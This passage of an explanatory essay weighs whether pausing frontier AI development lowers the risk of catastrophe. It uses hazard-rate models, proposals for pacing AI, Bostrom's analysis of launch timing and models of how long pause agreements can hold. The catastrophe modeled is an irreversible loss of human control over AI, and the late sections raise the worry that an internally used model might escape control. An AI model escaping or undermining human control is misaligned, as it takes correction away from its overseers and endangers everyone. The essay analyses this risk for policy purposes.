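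For the argument about speed, the most useful survey question would be "What would the yearly risk of extinction be if nobody developed any technology beyond today's?" The answer would estimate state risk directly. Forecasters could then estimate the risk with expected progress, and the difference would show how much danger they attribute to future technology. Respondents to the biology survey already estimated risk with and without particular AI abilities, but for epidemics that fall far short of extinction.

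## What does delay buy? The case of pacing AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which means controlling when systems above a given capability level get built. Pacing prolongs exposure to state risk, but it also gives people time to make later systems safer, so it may remove more danger than it adds. Whether it does depends largely on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

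### Proposals for slowing down

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the letter, describes four rules that the American government could impose. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers with existing models. A second rule would set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the results. A company would gain little by passing off capability work as safety research if its rivals could read the results. A third rule would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least some set time earlier, perhaps nine months.

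The fourth rule, the project's favorite, would limit existential risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month. The project concedes that this is enormously high. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The rule would also depend on the assessors' judgment, and companies would press them to call their systems safe.

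Amodei runs one of these companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has made a similar case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except in safety work. Regulators could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't specify the thresholds' values. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its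 next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Some critics want much more than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Such a pause would remove one of Amodei's objections, that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His other objections, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would remain.

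### The value of a month

The economist Li Gan's model gives a way to compare what a delay adds with what it removes. Its hazard rate, per month, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the most advanced AI. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the brackets, h(F) is the state hazard and the second term is the step hazard, with a speed exponent of 1. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S lowers both hazards by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to it halves them.

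Suppose a laboratory stops advancing for a month, does safety research, and then resumes the same path at the same pace. The pause has one drawback and one benefit.

The cost is the state hazard of the current model for that month, which Gan calls w.

The benefit comes later. If the month's research adds m to the stock of knowledge, it multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), which for small m removes a fraction m of it. The cumulative hazard still ahead is A (the letter that stood for the technology level in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model). So the research removes m × A, and

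value of a month's pause = mA − w.

The same formula applies to a one-year delay. Suppose the cumulative risk still ahead is 0.2 and the hazard while development is paused is 0.1 percent a year. The delay lowers total risk if m × 0.2 is more than 0.001, so a year's learning has to remove more than 0.5 percent of later hazard. If it removes 5 percent, the delay lowers cumulative risk by about 0.009 and raises the chance of survival from 81.9 to 82.6 percent. If it removes nothing, the delay adds 0.001 to cumulative risk.

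This has the same form as the earlier test for whether to wait for institutions to mature, but here waiting provides protection only if somebody does the research. The formula also changes the conclusion about step risk, because delaying a step makes it safer if people learn something useful in the meantime.

A delay is most attractive when today's systems are fairly harmless and later ones will be very dangerous, because w is then small and A is large. It is least attractive when today's systems are already dangerous and most of the danger will soon pass.

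### A scenario built on judgments

Gan applies the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Without a slowdown, AI gets from the first milestone to the second in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Its members' median estimates for the first milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

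Progress in the scenario is slow at first and then very fast. AI reaches the halfway point in capability only after about 15 months, and three quarters of the danger comes after that. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the value of a one-month pause at different dates if the laboratory keeps devoting its usual 5 percent of compute to safety research. Hazards are in units of cumulative risk.

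| Month when the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Removed by a month's learning (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value falls to zero at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to have around, and much of the hazard that new knowledge could have reduced is already in the past.

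If the laboratory takes a longer pause of 12 months at the start and moves the compute it was using for capability research into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

That result depends on an assumption about how well pauses work, so it is not evidence that they do. To set m, which represents how much safety research achieves, Gan started from the AI Futures Project's guess that its risk cap could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan modeled that policy as an initial 12-month pause with ordinary safety research and chose the value of m that makes the chance of catastrophe 40 percent. At that value, a month's research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

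So the scenario assumes that a year's pause is very useful. If the project had guessed 70 percent instead of 40, the same procedure would give a value of m about a sixth as large, and the pause with extra safety research would leave a 63 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 15. The project's guess was also about a policy that does more than delay development. Under a risk cap, companies would have a reason to withdraw a model found to misbehave, or to choose a safer design that costs more to run. Gan's fit treats the policy's whole effect as the result of a year of research.

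The finding that an early pause lowers risk is much more robust than the estimate of how much. At the start of the scenario, pausing adds a hazard of only 0.00235 a month, compared with a total of 1.39 still ahead. A month's pause therefore lowers overall risk if research during that month removes more than 0.17 percent of later hazard, about a fiftieth of the fitted value. Even if safety research were twenty times less productive than Gan assumes, an early pause would still lower risk, though by far less.

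Reducing the 75 percent figure by lowering every hazard in the model by the same proportion would not change the date at which pauses stop being worthwhile, because mA and w would shrink equally. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 10 percent and accepts the rest of the scenario, the 12-month pause lowers that chance to about 1.2 percent.

The model also gives rough estimates for current proposals. If every leading developer paused for six weeks at the start of the scenario, with ordinary safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 71 percent. A 90-day pause would lower it to 66 percent. A six-week delay by a single company would reduce the risk less, because its competitors would keep going.

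### Safety research without delay

Some of the benefit in these examples comes from doing more safety research, which doesn't necessarily require a delay. A laboratory could do that research with compute it would otherwise use to serve customers, and keep advancing at full speed.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* estimates the effect of this in the same scenario. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months, and the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. This doesn't delay any capabilities. For the same loss to customers, the best tested policy that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

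The better option depends on whether customers can use the compute from capability research as soon as development is complete. If they can, they lose a lot when development finishes late, so taking the compute for safety from them now does less harm. If they can't, they lose little from a delay, so delaying is better.

The 51 percent still looks worse than the 15 percent from a year's pause, but the pause gives the laboratory twelve more months and far more compute to learn with. Anyone arguing for pacing has to show that these extra months do more good than harm, not just that safety research is beneficial in general.

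### When nobody learns anything

If safety research achieves nothing, delay increases risk in Gan's model, as it does in the basic argument for faster progress. In the scenario, the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety lengthen the development period from 18 months to 30, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the research is useless. Restricting researchers to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay from that rule comes late, when each extra month is most dangerous.

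A complete pause can be an exception. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and keeps growing while the laboratory waits. When development resumes, the laboratory has more compute and gets through the later levels faster, so it spends more time at a fairly safe level and less at the dangerous ones. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, even though nobody has learned anything during the pause.

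This benefit is smaller if the pause begins later, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit also depends on the assumed speed exponent of 1. With a higher exponent, the rush after the pause could do more harm than good, which is what concerns people who warn about an "overhang" of unused compute.

### Whose survival counts

The only downside of pausing AI development considered so far is the hazard from AI already in use. Pausing would also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer if advanced AI would protect them from those dangers.

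In a simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021, humanity launches a superintelligent AI once, at a date of its choosing. The launch either destroys humanity or ends all other existential danger. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to those other dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarizes the result: the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

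A short calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe, s the rate at which research lowers p, and r the background hazard. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about s × p. It also carries a risk r of losing a future that would have had a 1 − p chance of going well. The two are equal when

s × p = r × (1 − p), so p = r / (r + s).

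If research lowers the danger, p, by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch when p has fallen to about 1 percent.

Bostrom's paper asks a different question, because it counts only the interests of people who are alive now. For them, the main cost of waiting is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom takes the average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise it to about 1,400 years. A person who must choose between launching now and never launching would live longer on average by launching if

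(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below 97 percent. On this view, comparing AI to Russian roulette is a mistake, since a person who declines that game is not already dying. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Waiting for a safer operation may still be sensible. The next table applies Binder's reasoning to both ways of counting. A launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and research lowers that at a rate of 10 percent a year. (People alive now also get to enjoy the years they spend waiting, which the last two rows take into account.)

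| Who counts, and what they face while waiting | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, Ord's nuclear, environmental and natural dangers | 0.003% | 0.03% | 74 years |
| Humanity, Stern's rate | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| People alive now, if success gives them 60 more years | 2.5% | 7% | 20 years |
| People alive now, if success gives them 1,400 more years | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |

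Someone who wants humanity to survive for as long as possible would therefore wait decades longer than someone who counts only present people, even if the two agree on every fact about AI. The first two rows also show how much the length of the wait depends on the current state risk.

The main objection to using Bostrom's paper as general advice about superintelligence is that it considers only people alive now. A 19 percent chance of extinction may be an acceptable gamble for someone who would otherwise die within a few decades, but it also puts at risk everyone who might live later. Bostrom knows this and leaves the wider question for other work. The paper cites his earlier result that, once future people count, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

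Among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor gain most from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off would therefore bring the best launch date forward. Caring less about the distant future tends to push it back, because much of the benefit is extra years of life centuries from now. But if life after a successful launch would be far better as well as longer, caring less about the distant future can bring the date forward instead.

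Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. With the figures in the last row, people alive now should launch at once if research lowers the danger by only 1 percent a year, because too many of them would die before the launch became much safer. They should wait about nine years if research lowers the danger by 10 percent a year, but only about four if it halves the danger each year, because the danger soon becomes small.

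### An early pause or a late one

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the very beginning. Bostrom instead advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the most advanced AI quickly and then delaying its release for a while.

Bostrom argues that safety researchers can achieve much more once they have the actual system to study, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their own work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fairly rapid for about a year, and much slower after that. In many versions of the model, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth developing AI faster beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

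Proponents of pacing also expect time to become more valuable as AI advances. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behavior that now worries researchers, so studying them would have revealed little about it.

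Gan tests how strong this effect has to be. The table shows the best month to begin a 12-month pause with extra safety research under different assumptions about how productivity changes and how much early knowledge remains useful for later models.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe if it starts in the best month |
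|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting the pause later is noticeably better only when research becomes more productive and much of what people learn early goes out of date. Even then, choosing the best month lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points, so the date matters much less than whether the pause happens. A bigger jump in productivity would strengthen the case for waiting. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria still applied to the models at the start of the scenario, almost none of the early knowledge would carry over.

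The two models also differ in how much harm a late pause does. In Gan's, the current AI system stays in use during the pause, and late in development that system is so dangerous that a month's pause does more harm than a month's research can prevent. In Bostrom's, a late pause does little harm because developers have built the advanced system but haven't released it, and people mostly go on facing the same risks of death as before.

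Which description is right may depend on how well a company can contain an unreleased system. Bostrom's description fits a system that stays safely inside a laboratory. But AI companies use their most capable models internally, including to build the next ones, and Gan worries that such a system might escape control. Bostrom also accepts that systems just short of the final one could spread dangerous abilities, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. A pause near the end would be safer if companies also stopped using their most dangerous models, but then those models couldn't help with safety research.

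### Keeping a pause going

A government might want to promise that danger will stay below some limit and that delay won't let a rival catch up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on the same unknown productivity.

In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times too high for an industry-wide limit of roughly 5 percent a month, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity if all compute goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

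Gan also describes a policy that does work if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety research and then repeats the original path of development. Because compute has quadrupled in the meantime, following that path takes only an eighth of the total compute, and the rest can go to safety. At the minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

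The one-year limit on delay comes from an estimate of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. An international agreement could allow a delay of years or even decades.

But such an agreement may get harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause by two countries in which each worries that the other will secretly resume. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In the paper's example, the weaker country would need 12 months at the start but less than six after two years. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to monitor more closely.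 Cooperation in this example remains worth the cost of monitoring for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040 would need cooperation to last 60 months.

If one country slows down alone, some rules that make its own laboratories safer can raise the danger for the world. In the same model, a monthly limit on risk and a ban on using the newest AI models for research both have this effect when the rival keeps racing. They slow the leader late in development, which lets the rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

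Bostrom lists other ways a pause can go wrong. It may come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work may move to military programs or to less careful countries. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of the technology. These failures affect different parts of Gan's sum. A pause that drives research underground probably lowers m, because outside safety researchers can no longer study the systems. A permanent ban means incurring w forever. If a false alarm makes a later pause impossible, the loss is whatever that later pause would have saved, which could be more than the early one achieved.
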